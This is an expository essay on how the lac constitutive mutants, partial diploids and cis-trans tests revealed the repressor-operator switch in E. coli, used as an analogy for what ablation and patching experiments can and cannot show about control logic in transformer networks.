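# The lac constitutive mutants and the use of ablation to find control logic in neural networks

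## The lac switch, neural network components and what ablation means

The *lac* constitutive mutants are strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that always make the proteins for using lactose, the sugar in milk. Ordinary *E. coli* makes these proteins only when lactose or one of its chemical relatives is present. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, François Jacob, Jacques Monod and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris used the mutants to work out how ordinary *E. coli* switches its lactose genes on and off. Geneticists often work this way, breaking something and reasoning from what goes wrong. In his Nobel lecture, *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, Jacob (1965) recommended looking in "suitably selected monsters" for a cell's normal mechanisms.

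Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, run similar experiments. In a method called ablation, they replace the output of part of a network with something uninformative and see how the network's behaviour changes. Both fields have to work out what a change in behaviour after removing a part reveals about the system's control logic, meaning which parts switch which others, in which direction, through which connection and under what condition. A bacterial gene is a discrete unit that geneticists can delete, but it is much less clear what the corresponding unit of a neural network would be, which makes the geneticists' reasoning harder to apply to networks.

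### The lactose switch from outside

Seen from outside, the switch has one input, an inducer, and three outputs, all proteins. The inducer is a small molecule related to lactose. Of the proteins, beta-galactosidase splits lactose into two simpler sugars, and permease brings lactose into the cell. The third, transacetylase, had no known function when Monod reviewed the system in *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (1965), and Macmillan's genetics textbook section *Discovery of the lac System* still describes it as dispensable. The cell makes almost none of the three proteins until an inducer is present, and then makes them all together, although each has its own gene.

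Hogness reported in *Induced Enzyme Synthesis* (1959) that bacteria growing on a food unrelated to lactose each contained about 20 active sites of beta-galactosidase (the spots on the enzyme where the reaction happens). Bacteria that had grown for long enough with an inducer each contained about 24,000. The rate of production had risen about 1,200-fold in less than two minutes, the shortest interval the methods could resolve. When the experimenters removed the inducer, the rate immediately fell back. The bacteria grew at about the same speed throughout, so the inducer was not simply speeding up the whole cell.

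When an inducer raises beta-galactosidase activity, the cells are making new enzyme rather than activating protein they already contained. Hogness, Monod and Melvin Cohn showed this by growing bacteria on radioactive sulfur without an inducer, then giving them ordinary sulfur and an inducer at the same moment. Any enzyme built from old protein would have been radioactive, but the enzyme they purified carried less than 1 percent of the radioactivity of fully labelled enzyme, which is about what contamination alone would leave. An experimenter can therefore measure how far the switch is on by tracking enzyme activity over time.

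The inducer works as a signal and need not be food. Monod tested a series of compounds related to lactose. Some strongly induced beta-galactosidase even though the enzyme could not split them, while others did not induce it at all even though it split them readily. Experimenters could therefore use an inducer that the cell cannot digest, such as the synthetic compound IPTG, and supply food separately. This lets them set the input to the switch without also changing the food supply. If the inducer is also the only food, a cell that happens to start with slightly more enzyme gets more energy, makes still more enzyme and outgrows its neighbours, which makes it hard to separate the workings of the switch from their consequences.

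Hogness used the word "constitutive" for a system that makes its enzyme at a high rate with no inducer added. The word describes the system rather than the enzyme, since the same enzyme can be inducible in one strain and constitutive in another.

### Genes, second copies, cis and trans

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes specify a protein. A mutation is a change in the DNA, and different versions of one gene are called alleles. A null mutant has lost a gene's function altogether, for instance because the gene is missing. *E. coli* normally carries a single circular chromosome with one copy of each gene, so there is no second copy to mask the effect of a mutation.

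When an organism has two different copies of a gene, the one whose effect shows is dominant and the one whose effect it masks is recessive, according to *Dominant*, a glossary entry from the US genome institute (NHGRI). To use this distinction in bacteria, Jacob and colleagues needed partial diploids, which are bacteria with a second copy of just a few genes. They made them with the F factor, a piece of DNA that passes from one bacterium to another and sometimes takes a neighbouring stretch of the chromosome with it. In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) wrote one such strain as i⁺z⁻/F-i⁺z⁺. The genes before the slash are on the chromosome and those after it are on the F factor. The z gene codes for beta-galactosidase, i is a regulatory gene, and plus and minus mark working and defective versions.

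A dominance test shows whether a mutation has a visible effect when a normal copy is also present. Another test shows which genes the mutation affects. A mutation acts in cis if it affects only genes on its own DNA molecule, and in trans if it also affects genes on another molecule in the same cell. To distinguish the two, geneticists need to know which molecule carries the gene that produced an enzyme. One way is to put the only working beta-galactosidase gene on one molecule and the only working permease gene on the other, so that the level of each enzyme reflects gene expression from a single molecule.

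Jacob explained the logic by describing a house with two doors. Each door has a small radio receiver, and two transmitters nearby send the same signal, which keeps the doors shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still sends the signal and both doors stay shut, so the damage is recessive. If one receiver breaks, its door opens no matter how many transmitters are working, so the damage is dominant. But only that door opens, so the damage acts in cis.

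With only one transmitter and one door, breaking either the transmitter or the receiver opens the door. Someone who could only break one part at a time and watch the door would get the same result from two parts that do different jobs. Jacob recalled that this made the two kinds of damage seem difficult to tell apart, until the group realised that a diploid would distinguish them.

### A transformer as a running sum

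A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as a code for the token at that position. The network then works through a stack of layers, and each component in a layer reads the stream (takes it as input), computes something and writes the result back by adding it. After *n* components have written, the stream at one position is

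*h* = *h*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

where *h*₀ is the starting code and each Δ is what one component added. A last step converts the final sum into scores for the next token. Later surveys trace this way of looking at the network to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Most components are attention heads or neurons. An attention head finds the positions relevant to the current one and adds information from them to the stream at the current position. A neuron belongs to a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function and adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by the result. The stream is the only channel between components in different layers (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). A learned feature is a direction in the space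 of the stream's numbers that researchers can match to a recognisable property of the text.

Researchers choose what counts as a component. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses attention heads and single neurons, while Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, also allow whole layers and modules. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour.

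Ablation can target a single component because each component adds a separate term to the running sum. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this additive structure as the reason researchers can examine one head or layer without interpreting the whole model at once. But every later component reads the sum, so changing one term alters both the output directly and what the later components compute and add. Components also read a rescaled version of the sum, a detail that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves out of its equations for simplicity. Removing a large term can therefore change how strongly all the other terms affect later components.

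### Ablation and patching

A component outputs *f*(*x*) when the network processes input *x*. The usual interventions differ in what they replace *f*(*x*) with.

- Zero ablation replaces *f*(*x*) with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces *f*(*x*) with the component's average output over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation, which Cirillo and colleagues call interchange ablation, replaces *f*(*x*) with *f*(*x*′), the component's output on some other input *x*′.
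- Activation patching copies a component's value from one run of the network into another, to see whether the behaviour of the first run comes with it.
- Path patching does the same along one connection only, so that one chosen later component receives the copied value while the rest of the network carries on with the original.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Ablating a head on this prompt tests whether the model still gives that answer without the head's normal output. Activation patching might instead take the head's output from the France prompt and insert it while the model processes "The capital of Italy is". If the score for "Paris" goes up, the head's output carries something that favours that answer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the standard procedure as three runs: a clean run that gives the right answer,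 a corrupted run on an input altered so that the model no longer gives that answer, and a patched run that repeats the corrupted run with selected values from the clean one. Resample ablation and activation patching use the same operation and differ mostly in purpose. Resample ablation is used to remove the information a component normally supplies on the current input, while activation patching is used to bring in information from another run.

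Zero ablation looks like the closest match to a null mutant, though a loose one. A cell without a gene lacks the gene's product, but later components still receive an ablated head's output as zero, a value the head may never produce in normal use. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka warn that zero ablation can introduce disruptions of its own for this reason, and the choice of replacement value can change the conclusion about a component.

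### Importance, role and control

Cirillo and colleagues give the usual interpretation of these experiments, which is that the component is causally responsible for the behaviour if the prediction shifts. "Responsible" can mean several things here, and each needs different evidence.

At minimum, an ablation result means that replacing a component's output changes the behaviour on some stated set of inputs. This is a causal finding, but a modest one. A mutation that cripples the machinery for building proteins will cut the production of beta-galactosidase, but that machinery is not the lactose switch. Similarly, wrecking an early layer of a language model may spoil its answers about capital cities along with everything else it does. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat ablation this way, as a method that identifies which components are essential and is not meant to uncover the causal relations between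 them.

A claim about role goes further and describes what the component does. Monod's group studied strains they called cryptic, which could make beta-galactosidase but could not use lactose and its relatives. Judged only by its failure to use the sugar, a cryptic strain looks like one with no working beta-galactosidase. The group found the difference by tracking a radioactive relative of lactose, which built up inside ordinary induced bacteria but not inside cryptic ones. This is how they discovered permease, which brings the sugar into the cell and which the cryptic strains lacked. Permease and beta-galactosidase both mattered to the use of lactose, and the group needed a different measurement to learn what each did. For a network, the corresponding evidence would be which inputs a component responds to, what it writes to the stream, and whether copying in its value from another input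 changes the answer as the proposed role predicts.

To say that A controls B is to say that A switches B up or down through a particular connection and under a particular condition. Even the sign of the effect can be hard to determine. An inducer might start the production of beta-galactosidase, or it might disable something that was blocking production. Monod and Cohn discussed the second possibility, not very seriously at first, as the "theory of double bluff". Both accounts predict that adding inducer leads to enzyme production. Removing a part helps, since losing an activator should leave the genes off and losing a repressor should leave them on. But removal shows only the sign of the part's overall effect on the output. If A strengthens a repressor B, losing A also turns the genes on, even though A's effect on B is positive.

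Gating also includes the condition, since one component determines whether another signal takes effect. For example, suppose a signal *s* and a component *g* are each either 0 or 1. One network could subtract *g* from *s*, while another could use *g* as a gate that blocks *s*.

| *s* | *g* | Subtraction: *s* − *g* | Gate: *s*(1 − *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
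| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *s* and *g* are both 1, zero-ablating *g* raises the output from 0 to 1 in either network. This shows that *g* holds the output down, but not that it gates anything. The networks respond differently only when *s* is 0. Ablating *g* then raises the subtracting network's output from −1 to 0 but leaves the gated network's output unchanged. Evidence for a gate therefore has to come from varying the signal and the supposed gate together. Even the full table doesn't show whether *g* acts on the signal directly or through a third component. Finding that out requires intervening on the connection itself.

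## What the constitutive mutants showed

A strain that makes beta-galactosidase without an inducer must have a fault in its controls, but the fault could lie in any of many different controls. The Paris group learned a little from its constitutive mutants before it could make diploids. Monod recalled that the mutants constantly made permease and transacetylase as well as beta-galactosidase. One mutation was changing the output of three separate genes, and the group concluded that it lay in a fourth gene close by, which they called *i* (now *lacI*). Biologists then expected one gene to specify one enzyme, so a gene that controlled three others was an anomaly, and nobody knew how it controlled them.

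### An internal inducer or a missing inhibitor

Monod first explained the constitutive mutants as cells that make their own inducer of the lactose enzymes. He had long wanted a single mechanism for enzymes that cells make on demand and enzymes they make all the time. Under a theory he called "generalized induction," every enzyme needs an inducer, and the cell makes some of the inducers itself.

The alternative was that ordinary cells contain an inhibitor that keeps the lactose genes off. A constitutive mutant would lack the inhibitor, and an inducer added from outside would work by disabling it.

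Both explanations predict the behavior already observed in cells with one copy of each gene. They make different predictions for a cell that has both the normal allele, i⁺, and the constitutive allele, i⁻. If i⁻ leads the cell to make an inducer, the cell should still make it when i⁺ is present, and so produce enzyme with nothing added. The constitutive allele would then be dominant. If i⁺ makes an inhibitor, one working copy may well be enough to keep the genes off, and the constitutive allele would be recessive. The philosophers Yeh and Chen report in *Intervention as both Test and Exploration* that the Paris group expected the constitutive allele to be dominant.

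### The 1959 mating experiment

Arthur Pardee, who was spending a year at the Pasteur Institute, tested this with Jacob and Monod in an experiment published in 1959. Biologists call it PaJaMo, after the three names. Stable partial diploids did not exist yet, so the experimenters used mating. A donor bacterium slowly injects its chromosome into a recipient, which temporarily has two copies of the genes that have entered. The donor's cytoplasm (the contents of the cell around the chromosome) stays behind, so the new diploid, or zygote, starts out with only the recipient's proteins and small molecules. By choosing which strain was the donor, the experimenters could combine the same genes in either strain's cytoplasm.

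One of their strains was normal (z⁺i⁺), and the other was defective in both genes (z⁻i⁻). Neither makes beta-galactosidase without an inducer, because the normal strain keeps the gene for the enzyme switched off and the double mutant has no working copy of it. Any enzyme that appeared without an inducer therefore had to come from zygotes.

The first surprise was that no enzyme appeared when the double mutant was the donor and the normal strain was the recipient. An i⁻ gene had entered a cell with a working z⁺ gene, and if i⁻ caused the cell to make an internal inducer, the cell should have started producing beta-galactosidase.

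The opposite cross put z⁺i⁺ into a z⁻i⁻ recipient. *PaJoMo ZI Mutation Graph* (Qiao, 2025) reports that without an inducer, the zygotes began making beta-galactosidase almost at once, continued for about two hours and then stopped. With an inducer, they made it at a constant rate throughout. When the experimenters added an inducer to zygotes that had stopped, synthesis resumed, which showed that the cells had changed from constitutive to inducible and had not died or lost the ability to make the enzyme.

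A normal donor makes its own beta-galactosidase when an inducer is present, which could have confused the measurements in this cross. To prevent this, the experimenters used donors sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin and recipients resistant to it, and grew the mated cells in streptomycin, according to Memorial University's *Genetic Regulatory Mechanisms in the Synthesis of Proteins*, a summary of the 1961 paper in which Jacob and Monod set out the whole theory.

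An inhibitor accounts for both crosses. The z⁻i⁻ recipient had never had a working *i* gene, so its cytoplasm contained no inhibitor and the incoming z⁺ gene could produce enzyme. The accompanying i⁺ gene began to make inhibitor, and after about two hours there was enough to shut z⁺ down. In the cross that gave no enzyme, the recipient already contained enough inhibitor to block z⁺. Monod noted that z⁺ worked at its maximum rate from the beginning, while the dominance of i⁺ appeared very slowly. The two genes lie close together on the chromosome and enter the recipient at nearly the same time, so the delay probably reflects the time the inhibitor takes to accumulate.

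The two hours of synthesis also bore on a question that Pardee, Jacob and Monod called the "most critical" one, whether *i* and *z* were parts of a single gene. They reasoned that if so, *i* could affect only the *z* on its own DNA molecule and could not act through the cytoplasm. In that case z⁺, which entered the recipient attached to i⁺, should have stayed off from the start without an inducer. Synthesis occurred anyway, so they concluded that *i* acts through a product in the cytoplasm. The time course alone did not establish this, because a product that took two hours to build up and then acted only on the DNA molecule it came from would have given the same curve. Stable diploids later ruled out that possibility.

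### Double bluff

If *i* makes an inhibitor, an inducer must work by inhibiting the inhibitor, the "double bluff" that Monod and Cohn had debated. Monod later thought he had been blind not to take this idea seriously sooner, because his own laboratory had already come across inhibition of this kind. He and Germaine Cohen-Bazire had studied an enzyme that bacteria use to make the amino acid tryptophan, hoping to support generalized induction. They found that tryptophan shuts down production of the enzyme. This was the first known case of enzyme repression, and Monod remarked that they had discovered it while trying to prove a false hypothesis.

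He had also seen how easily inhibition can pass for induction. Henry Vogel and Bernard Davis had a mutant that needed either arginine or a related compound, acetylornithine, to grow. Cells fed acetylornithine made an enzyme that acts on it, and cells fed arginine did not. Vogel and Davis concluded that acetylornithine induced the enzyme. Monod pointed out to Vogel that arginine might instead be inhibiting its production, and that feeding cells only one of the compounds could not show which explanation was right. Feeding cells both compounds showed that arginine inhibits production of the enzyme.

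The physicist Leo Szilard connected these ideas at a seminar while passing through Paris, proposing that induction in general might work by countering a repressor. The group had only just obtained the first mating results and was unsure how to interpret them. Monod recalled that Szilard's talk removed his doubts about this "double bluff" long before he could be certain of it.

He was right to distinguish conviction from certainty, since one variant of the internal-inducer model is consistent with the mating experiment. Suppose that every cell makes an internal inducer and that i⁺ makes an enzyme that destroys it. An i⁻ cell would accumulate the inducer and be constitutive. A zygote that received i⁺ would make beta-galactosidase for a while, then stop as the new enzyme destroyed the inducer. The i⁺ allele would be dominant, as it would also be if its product blocked the genes directly. Yeh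 and Chen describe i⁺ as having this role in the group's internal-inducer model, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that i⁻ would be dominant.

On either account, losing the product of *i* turns the lactose genes on. The accounts differ on whether the product acts on the genes' own machinery or removes something that activates them, and dominance is consistent with both. Memorial University lists direct action by the repressor among the conclusions of the 1961 paper. Monod had some indirect evidence for this. His colleagues had followed radioactive inducers through living cells and found no sign that induction changed them chemically, which counts against an enzyme that destroys the inducer, at least for the inducers that experimenters add. Direct proof came only after biochemists purified the repressor.

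### Whether the repressor came from the data

Fry (2024), in *The discovery of archaea*, summarises a dispute between two philosophers about how Pardee, Jacob and Monod arrived at the repressor theory. Kenneth Schaffner argued that they deduced it from their experimental results, using the same kind of reasoning to find the theory as to justify it. He was opposing the common view that scientists find theories by intuition and use logic only to test them. Marcel Weber replied that the group found the theory by analogy with enzymes already known to be repressible, and justified it by different reasoning.

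Weber objects only to the claim that Monod reached the repressor model by deduction. In a passage that Yeh and Chen quote, he is willing to grant that the model follows deductively from the complete results "plus some background assumptions". Those assumptions have to contribute a lot, because the mating results are also compatible with the inducer-destroying enzyme. Someone who already knew of several repressible enzymes would find a repressor the more natural explanation, but that is an argument from analogy.

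Monod's account of the tryptophan enzyme and of Szilard's seminar favours Weber on the history. A prize lecture is weak evidence for the order of someone's thoughts several years earlier, but Jacob also remembered an analogy, with bacterial viruses. Some viruses lie dormant in a bacterium's chromosome. When a donor carrying one mates with a recipient that has none, the virus often becomes active and destroys the recipient. Jacob took this to mean that something in the donor's cytoplasm, missing from the recipient's, had kept the virus dormant. Macmillan quotes Jacob recalling that he realised, while bored and daydreaming, that the virus and lactose experiments were the same: "Same situation. Same result". According to Qiao, Monod resisted the comparison at first.

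Schaffner also did not claim a full derivation of the lactose switch. In his 1974 abstract, listed by PhilArchive, he says he analysed the repressor model and not the "fully developed Jacob-Monod operon theory". That theory added a site for the repressor to act on, and the route from hypothesis to experiment is easier to follow for this addition.

### Predicting the operator

Jacob argued that if a specific repressor exists, the cell must contain a specific target for it. He compared the system to radio-controlled doors, with the *i* gene as the transmitter and the target as the receiver. Constitutive mutants should therefore fall into two classes: recessive mutants with damage in *i*, and dominant, cis-acting mutants with damage in the target.

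Jacob and colleagues presented the receiver as a hypothesis at the start of their 1960 note and named it the operator. Their reason for proposing it was that a single regulatory gene governs several neighbouring genes together. A shared operator next to those genes, sensitive to the repressor, would explain this. They then derived what operator mutations should look like. One that made the operator insensitive to the repressor should switch on the whole group of genes without an inducer, should be dominant, and should affect only genes in cis. (They also predicted mutations that would silence the whole group, and thought they had found them in mutants called o⁰, an interpretation that did not last.)

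A published paper may not follow the order of the laboratory work, but Jacob gave the same order in his lecture. He added that, besides the prediction, virus mutants had encouraged the group to look for similar mutants in the lactose system. Virus researchers had long had mutants of both the transmitter and the receiver type without understanding what they were.

The search needed stable diploids, which the group had by then built with the F factor. They isolated constitutive mutants from the strain i⁺z⁻/F-i⁺z⁺. A mutation that destroys one of this strain's two *i* genes leaves the other still making repressor, so the cell remains inducible and the mutation goes unnoticed. Any constitutive mutants found in the strain are therefore likely to have a dominant mutation. The mutants the group found this way are called oᶜ, or *lacO*ᶜ.

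### Reading the diploid table

The table combines results that Macmillan presents for the main types of strain. The bacteria grew on glycerol, a food unrelated to lactose, with or without the synthetic inducer IPTG. A plus means the cells made the enzyme, and a minus means they made little or none. Any *i* or *o* gene not listed in a genotype is normal.

| Row | Genotype | Beta-galactosidase, no inducer | Beta-galactosidase, with inducer | Permease, no inducer | Permease, with inducer |
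|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i⁺o⁺z⁺y⁺ | − | + | − | + |
| 2 | i⁻z⁺y⁺ | + | + | + | + |
| 3 | oᶜz⁺y⁺ | + | + | + | + |
| 4 | i⁺z⁻y⁺/F-i⁻z⁺y⁺ | − | + | − | + |
| 5 | i⁻z⁻y⁺/F-i⁺z⁺y⁻ | − | + | − | + |
| 6 | o⁺z⁻y⁺/F-oᶜz⁺y⁻ | + | + | − | + |
| 7 | iˢz⁺y⁺ | − | − | − | − |
| 8 | iˢz⁺y⁺/F-i⁺z⁺y⁺ | − | − | − | − |

Row 1 shows the ordinary switch. Rows 2 and 3 show the two constitutive mutants with one copy of each gene, and their measurements are identical. Nobody could tell from these measurements alone that one strain has lost its repressor while the other makes a working repressor but has an operator that does not respond to it.

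In row 4, the only working *z* gene is on the F factor beside i⁻, and the only working *i* gene is on the chromosome. The cell makes beta-galactosidase only when it has an inducer. So i⁺ is dominant, and it can control a *z* gene on a different DNA molecule. The mating experiment had left open the possibility that the product of *i* acts only on its own DNA molecule, but then this *z* gene would have stayed on without an inducer.

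In row 5, z⁺ is on the same molecule as i⁺, and y⁺ (the working permease gene) is on the same molecule as i⁻. Both enzymes are inducible, so the single i⁺ gene controls both z⁺ on its own molecule and y⁺ on the other molecule in the cell.

Row 6 has the same arrangement for the operator. The working *z* gene is next to oᶜ, and the working *y* gene is next to a normal operator. Now the cell makes beta-galactosidase all the time but permease only with an inducer. Row 3 shows that an oᶜ mutation does make permease constitutive when it is in cis to *y*, so its effect on a gene depends on which DNA molecule the gene is on. Jacob's course summary for 1966–67, published online by the Collège de France (2023), describes the same cis-only effect for all three lactose proteins.

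The pluses don't show some differences in amount. Jacob and colleagues described genes in cis to oᶜ as only "partially constitutive". Memorial University attributes this to a damaged operator that still binds some repressor, so an inducer can raise production further. The 1960 note also compared the two copies of *z* more directly. Some defective *z* alleles produce a protein that antibodies can detect even though it has no enzyme activity. The group paired one of these with a normal *z* so they could measure the product of each copy separately in the same cell. Only the copy next to oᶜ was active without an inducer.

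Cells made more product from the *z* gene on the F factor than from the *z* gene on the chromosome, apparently because they carried several F factors per chromosome. The useful comparison is therefore between the same gene with and without an inducer. Comparing the amount of product from the F factor with the amount from the chromosome would mix the effect of the operator with that of copy number.

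Dominance alone would not have identified the operator either. Memorial University describes another class of constitutive mutant, i⁻ᵈ, which is dominant even though the repressor is what is damaged. Repressor molecules work in groups of four, and a defective molecule disables the normal ones it joins. A search for dominant constitutive mutants could therefore easily pick up i⁻ᵈ mutants. A cis-trans test distinguishes them from oᶜ mutants, because a shortage of working repressor affects the genes on both DNA molecules.

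Jacob and colleagues concluded from the cis-only effect that the operator does not act through a mobile product of its own, but they could not conclude that it acts as DNA. A cell makes a protein by first copying the gene into a short-lived messenger molecule, and one messenger carries the copies of all three lactose genes. If the messenger also carried a copy of the operator, a repressor could act there, and a damaged operator would still affect only the genes copied along with it. The 1960 note left open whether the operator acts in the DNA or in the messenger. Macmillan reports that later sequencing did find a copy of the operator in the messenger. Jacob himself favoured DNA because he thought it was the only simple place at which a repressor could "stop everything at once". According to *Repressor and Its Action*, he and Monod put this forward as speculation.

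### Mutants that no inducer can switch on

The i⁻ and oᶜ mutants do not show what the inducer acts on. Monod had long supposed that the inducer must bind the enzyme whose production it triggers. Monod, Perrin and Jacob tested this with mutants whose altered beta-galactosidase had no affinity for lactose-like compounds. Induction still worked perfectly in these mutants, so the inducer had to act on something else.

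The repressor was the obvious candidate, but nobody had isolated it. Monod compared himself to a police inspector who must sketch an assassin from clues. The repressor had to recognise both the operator and the inducer. A mutation that spoiled its recognition of the operator would make the cell constitutive. If a mutation spoiled only its recognition of the inducer, the repressor should stay on the operator even when inducer was present. Because this repressor could reach every operator in the cell, the mutation should be dominant in both cis and trans.

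Monod and his colleagues isolated two mutants with these properties and called them iˢ, for super-repressed. Row 7 of the table shows that an iˢ cell makes neither enzyme even with an inducer. Alone, this is as ambiguous as a constitutive phenotype, since many kinds of damage can stop a cell from using lactose. Row 8 is more informative because the diploid has a normal *i* gene and normal copies of *z* and *y* on a second molecule, and still makes neither enzyme. A broken enzyme gene could not have that effect, because the second copy would make up for it.

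The way iˢ strains recover supports the same interpretation. *Superrepressors of the lac Operon* notes that when these strains regain the ability to use lactose, they become constitutive. This makes sense if the original mutation produced a repressor that stayed bound. A second mutation that destroys this repressor allows the genes to be expressed but leaves the cell unable to switch them off.

Later work showed that the iˢ repressor is not always insensitive to the inducer. *Superrepressors of the lac Operon* describes a larger family of iˢ mutants, most of which responded to some inducers, though only at higher concentrations than normal cells need. A few responded almost normally to IPTG. Weaker binding of the inducer would explain these results, but so would tighter binding to the operator, or a failure to release the operator once the inducer has bound. Experiments in living cells could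 not distinguish between these explanations. The mutants are good evidence that the inducer works through the product of *i*, but much weaker evidence about which step in the repressor's action has changed.

Monod also considered the possibility that two substances are involved rather than one, with one recognising the inducer, the other recognising the operator, and the two recognising each other. Experiments by Suzanne Bourgeois, Cohn and Leslie Orgel made this unlikely by showing that i⁻ and iˢ mutations fall within the same functional gene.

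### Combining iˢ with oᶜ

Because iˢ keeps the genes off and oᶜ keeps them on, geneticists can combine the two mutations to see which masks the other's effect, a test of epistasis. If the repressor works by acting on the operator, oᶜ should mask iˢ and the cell should make enzyme, because the iˢ repressor stays bound to a normal operator but cannot bind the mutant one. If the repressor blocks the genes at some point beyond the operator, iˢ should mask oᶜ and the cell should make no enzyme.

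If a cell with both mutations on a single chromosome were constitutive, the reason might be that oᶜ had somehow stopped the cell from making the iˢ repressor. A diploid avoids this ambiguity if iˢ sits beside a normal operator on one DNA molecule and oᶜ sits on the other. Jacob and Monod reported in 1961 that such diploids were constitutive. The genes next to oᶜ stayed on despite a repressor that can shut down genes on a second DNA molecule, as row 8 shows.

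Row 6 shows that oᶜ frees the genes beside it, and the natural explanation is that the operator no longer responds to the repressor. But a mutation that created a new, independent starting point for those genes could look similar if the repressor did not block it, and neither the earlier cis-trans test nor the iˢ diploid excludes this. The iˢ diploid does show, as the earlier test did not, that the lactose genes on one molecule can work while an active repressor is present in the same cell, so their activity cannot come from a general loss of repressor. The case for a binding site rests on this result together with the single class of target that both the normal and the iˢ repressor seem to need.

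### Putting the lactose genes under purine control

All of these tests change a part of the lactose switch to see how the lactose genes respond. In 1965, Jacob, Agnes Ullmann and Monod instead studied deletions that joined the lactose genes to a different switch. On the map in the 1960 note, the *i* gene and the operator lie at one end of the lactose region. Further along the chromosome in that direction is a gene labelled Ad, which the cell needs to make adenine, one of the purines used to build DNA. A deletion that runs from inside the lactose region to the purine genes removes the lactose operator and leaves the remaining lactose genes attached to a purine operon, a group of genes that the cell turns down when it has purines available.

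In the fused strains, purines controlled the surviving lactose genes, which no longer responded to lactose inducers. When the cells had a supply of purines, they made less of the lactose proteins, although those proteins have nothing to do with purines.

A constitutive mutant shows that the lactose genes can escape their usual control, but it doesn't show whether their response to lactose is partly built into the genes themselves. The fusion joins intact lactose genes to a new control region, and their response then depends on that region. However, the deletion that creates the fusion removes a long stretch of other DNA along with the operator. It replaces both the site where a repressor acts and the point where the cell starts copying the genes into messenger RNA. The fusion therefore locates the control only to the end of the operon where copying begins, and the oᶜ mutants are still needed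 to identify the operator within that region.

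## What the mutants missed or got wrong

Jacob and Monod were right that a repressor acts on an operator to keep the lactose genes off. But later experiments overturned several of their other claims, and they missed parts of the switch that their mutants could not reveal. Most of these mistakes came from plausible reasoning about what happens when a part breaks.

### The o⁰ mutants

The group had predicted operator mutants that would silence the adjacent genes, and it took the o⁰ mutants for these. The o⁰ mutants made none of the three proteins, with or without an inducer, and the damage acted only in cis. An operator too damaged to let the adjacent genes switch on would have had the same effects.

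The o⁰ mutations were actually in the *z* gene. A cell reads a messenger three letters at a time. Most triplets specify an amino acid, the building block of proteins, but three of them end the protein. The o⁰ mutations put one of these stop triplets near the beginning of *z*, so the cell made only a useless fragment of beta-galactosidase. They also silenced the other two genes, because all three share one messenger and a cell that stops translating early in *z* translates little of the rest. Geneticists call this effect polarity.

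A cis-trans test could not expose the mistake, because a polar mutation, like an operator mutation, affects only genes on its own DNA molecule. Jonathan Beckwith found the evidence in the early 1960s, when he showed that suppressors could restore the function of the lactose genes in o⁰ mutants. Suppressors are mutations elsewhere in the chromosome that let the cell insert an amino acid at a stop triplet and continue making the protein. They help only where the cell is translating a message into protein, so the o⁰ mutations had to lie in a protein-coding sequence.

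*Some Properties of Insertion Mutations in the lac Operon* describes a clear case of polarity. Of 18 strains with mutations in one segment of *z*, 14 made no detectable permease or transacetylase. Yet mutants of this kind had a working *i* gene and made almost normal amounts of the early pieces of beta-galactosidase, so expression was starting normally and failing further along. Someone who measured only the finished enzymes would have found all three missing and might well have blamed the control system.

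The misreading of o⁰ also distorted the map. If o⁰ and oᶜ mutations damage the same site, that site must both respond to the repressor and start gene expression. Without the o⁰ mutants, there was little reason to think one site did both. Eron, Beckwith and Jacob give the corrected order in *Deletion of Translational Start Signals in the lac Operon of E. coli*: promoter, operator, *z*, *y*, *a*. The promoter is where the cell begins copying the genes into messenger RNA.

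Mapping a mutation to the promoter did not guarantee a correct interpretation either. Strains with the L1 deletion, which removes part of the promoter, are almost fully constitutive. The deletion also extends into the *i* gene, and *Strains with the Promoter Deletion L1 Synthesize An Altered lac Repressor* attributes the constitutive expression to that damage. Someone who considered only the promoter might conclude that the missing DNA had kept the genes off.

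### What the repressor is made of

The mutants did not show what kind of molecule the *i* gene produced. Jacob and Monod first suggested RNA, based on reports, mentioned in *Repressor and Its Action*, that cells kept making repressor in the presence of inhibitors that were supposed to block protein synthesis. *The lac repressor* (Lewis, 2005) adds that they initially favored the messenger over DNA as the repressor's target, a view Jacob later dropped.

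The inference from inhibitors was weak because a cell needs very little repressor. EcoliWiki's *Number of molecules per cell* lists the first measurement, by Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill in 1966, as 8 to 12 repressors per cell, each a group of four protein chains. An inhibitor could stop nearly all protein synthesis and still let a cell make ten repressors.

Suppressors again provided better evidence. Suzanne Bourgeois, Cohn and Orgel in 1965, and Müller-Hill in 1966, described *i* mutants in which a stop triplet had destroyed the repressor. Suppressors, which change how the cell reads stop triplets, restored it. They could not have done so if the working product of *i* were RNA that the cell never translates, so the repressor had to be a protein, or at least contain one.

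Gilbert and Müller-Hill then isolated the repressor. They had no way to watch a protein switch genes off in a test tube, so they looked for one that binds the inducer IPTG. They put cell extract in a bag whose walls let small molecules through but hold proteins back, and placed the bag in a solution of radioactive IPTG. If something in the extract binds IPTG, more radioactivity collects inside the bag than outside. They used this signal to follow the protein through purification. Extracts from iˢ mutants and from cells without a working *i* gene did not show the binding, which linked the protein to the gene. According to Lewis, the repressor makes up less than 0.002 percent of the protein in a cell. Strains that make far more of it, reported in 1968, later gave biochemists enough for detailed study.

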